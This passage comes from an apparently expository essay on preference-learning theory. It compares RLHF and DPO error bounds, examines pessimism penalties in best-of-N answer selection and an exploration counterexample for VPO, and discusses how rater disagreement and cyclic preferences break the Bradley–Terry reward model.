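Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, compare the two methods when data are limited. They assume a finite number of responses, a reward that is linear in d_R known features, and a policy whose log-probabilities are linear in d_P known features, apart from the normalising term. With n comparisons and perfect optimization, the shortfall from the best possible reward is of order

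√(d_R/n) for RLHF and d_P/(βn) for DPO,

ignoring logarithmic factors, how well the data cover the features, and the cost of the KL penalty itself.

With 4,096 features each for the reward and the policy, and β = 0.1, these formulas give 0.20 for RLHF and 0.41 for DPO after 100,000 comparisons. After a million, they give 0.064 for RLHF and 0.041 for DPO. DPO overtakes RLHF at about 410,000 comparisons, or at about 41 million if the policy needs ten times as many features as the reward.

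DPO's formula has the penalty strength β in the denominator, so a weak penalty makes its estimate worse, but a strong one keeps the policy close to the reference model. The best compromise is β of order √(d_P/n), which gives DPO a shortfall of the same order. The comparison then depends on whether the reward or the policy has fewer features. The policy will rarely need fewer features than the reward, because the DPO theorem also requires policy features that can express any reward in the class.

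If the true reward isn't linear and the best linear approximation is off by up to ε, RLHF has an additional error of up to 2ε, which more data can't remove. DPO can avoid this error by lowering β as the amount of data grows, provided its policy class still contains an optimal policy. This agrees with the case where Shi and colleagues found an advantage for DPO.

Nika and colleagues also conclude that RLHF has the smaller shortfall when n is less than the number of features, which they say is usual for large language models. But √(d/n) is then above 1, and d/(βn) is even larger if β is below 1. Rewards in their setting lie between 0 and 1, so neither figure is very informative. No one knows which values to use for d_R and d_P, either, when training changes the features of both networks.

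Shi and colleagues found another advantage for RLHF when only k of the d reward features matter. Reward learning can use this sparsity to reach a squared error of order k·log(d)/n. In their construction DPO can't, and its error is at least of order d/n. With d = 4,096 and k = 40, DPO needs about 12 times as many comparisons. But the better rate again requires an impractical search. A more practical estimator has an error of order √(k·log(d)/n), which is below d/n only up to about 50,000 comparisons, if we ignore constants.

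### Pessimism without its theorem

A principle may still be useful when its theorem doesn't apply. The pessimism theorem is about a learner that subtracts a penalty computed from the features of the rated pairs. In the best-of-N experiments described earlier, Yu and colleagues instead used a neural network's prediction error as the penalty, and accuracy on GSM8K still rose by almost 10 points with 512 answers to choose from.

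The penalty also helped on the harder problems of MATH-500, although the network had trained only on answers to GSM8K questions. The reward model's accuracy peaked at 11.5% and fell to 8.5% with 512 answers, compared with 10.1% with the penalty. As on BigBench-Hard, the penalty worked better alone, reaching 11.9%.

Even on GSM8K, the reward model added little. Yu and colleagues varied the weight on the penalty from 0 (reward model only) to 1 (penalty only). Accuracy with 512 answers was 71.2% at a weight of 0, 76.0% at 0.4, 81.0% at 0.8 and 79.8% at 1. Most of the gain came from choosing typical answers, whereas in the theory pessimism corrects an informative estimate where data are sparse.

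Two of their examples suggest that "typical" may have partly meant "in the requested format". For a word problem about laundry, the answer that the reward model scored highest among 1,000 was long, wrong, and not in the requested format. The penalty moved it to 996th place. For another problem, the penalty raised a short, correct answer in the right format from 976th place to first. Some of the improvement may therefore come from detecting the format.

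The penalty's design also affected accuracy. When the network predicted a random network's features instead of the reward model's, the best accuracy with 512 answers was 74.9%. A larger network predicted the reward model's features more accurately but selected worse answers, probably because it also predicted the features of unfamiliar answers well. The theorem for linear rewards doesn't cover how to choose the prediction target or the network's size.

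By contrast, an earlier method with stronger guarantees keeps the whole distribution of selected answers close to the language model's own. Yu and colleagues report that this stops accuracy from falling as the number of answers grows, but that it has rarely beaten ordinary best-of-N with a well-chosen N. Their own method beat that baseline on GSM8K. They used a language model from 2024 and a main reward model from 2023, so the size of the effect may differ for current models.

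### What simple models are good for

Theorists can reply that a model needn't be realistic to guide the design of algorithms. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) gives a good example with only three responses and no prompts. Response A has a reward of 1, and B and C have rewards of 0.

VPO is an algorithm that explores by favouring responses that might be much better than a fixed baseline. Suppose the baseline usually writes A, but the first comparison happens to be between B and C. This comparison gives no information about how B or C compares with A, so VPO treats both as potentially much better than A. It then samples two responses from its new policy, which are again almost certain to be B or C. Comparing them gives no information about A, so the uncertainty remains and VPO repeats the mistake of favouring B and C.

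Li and Yan prove that, with probability at least 16%, this continues for exp(R_max/β)/2 rounds, where R_max is the largest reward in the learner's assumed range. With R_max = 1 and β = 0.1, that is about 11,000 rounds. With β = 0.02, a value in the range that worked best for InstructGPT, it is more than 10^21.

One could instead compare each new response with one from the reference model, as XPO does in their reading. But if the reference model usually writes something very bad, the new response nearly always wins, so the learner can't tell a good response from an excellent one. They therefore propose comparing a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy. Both should improve over time, and comparing them gives information about the differences that made the current policy attractive.

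The regret bound for this rule is useless for text. It contains a term of order A²·√T, where A is the number of responses and T is the number of rounds. With 10^2500 responses, the bound on average regret falls below 1 only after about 10^10,000 rounds. The bound also assumes no prompts. But the advice about which pairs to compare doesn't depend on the number of responses, and developers could test it on a language model.

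Practitioners can object that nobody can check whether such advice applies to their model. Most bounds hold only up to unknown constants, and many premises concern every possible response. In their theory of how RLHF generalizes, Li and colleagues assume that the training prompts cover the features of every response to every prompt, except for an error that shrinks at least as fast as 1/n. A developer can't verify this for 10^2500 responses. The theory also assumes the learner already has the true reward, rather than learning one from comparisons, and its supporting experiments are simulations with 24 and 32 features. Li and colleagues warn that applying the guarantees without allowing for misspecification could lead people to underestimate alignment errors.

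The objection is stronger against guarantees than against counterexamples. A guarantee holds for every problem that meets its premises but may not hold for others. A counterexample with three responses shows that an algorithm can fail even when the problem is simple in almost every respect. It also describes a mechanism that developers can look for in a real training run, for instance by checking whether a method repeatedly selects responses of the same kind for raters to compare. Because the mechanism may be rare in practice, a counterexample justifies testing an algorithm but not rejecting it.

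### Failures that have nothing to do with the number of responses

Some problems with preference learning come from the assumption that everyone's choices reflect a single true reward. These problems would remain even if every prompt had only three possible responses.

Suppose half of the raters strongly prefer a short answer to a detailed one, and the other half prefer the detailed answer just as strongly. Each answer then wins half of the comparisons, so the Bradley–Terry model gives them equal rewards, as it would if every rater were indifferent. More comparisons would only reduce the uncertainty in this estimate.

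Disagreement also causes errors when no raters hold opposite views. Suppose half of the raters give response A a reward 4 higher than B, and B a reward 4 higher than C, while the other half are indifferent. Then A beats B 74% of the time, and B beats C equally often. A single reward that fits these two results predicts that A beats C 89% of the time, but the true figure is 75% because the indifferent raters still choose at random.

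In principle, one can handle disagreement between raters by including the rater in the context. The reward then depends on the rater, the prompt and the response, and the problem is again an ordinary contextual bandit. The learner would also have to apply what it learns from one rater to others, so some researchers assume that raters differ only in how they weight a few shared reward functions.

This doesn't help if one person's preferences form a cycle. Someone might prefer A to B because it is more accurate, B to C because it is friendlier, and C to A because it is shorter. A reward function r would have to satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible. The learner then needs a different goal, such as a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time.

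A developer can distinguish these failures from those caused by a huge set of actions. For a few prompts, the developer can choose three responses, have many people compare every pair, and ask some of them to repeat their comparisons. With so few responses, each can have its own reward, so bad features or missing coverage can't cause a poor fit. If these rewards still predict the comparisons badly, the assumed model of people's preferences is wrong.
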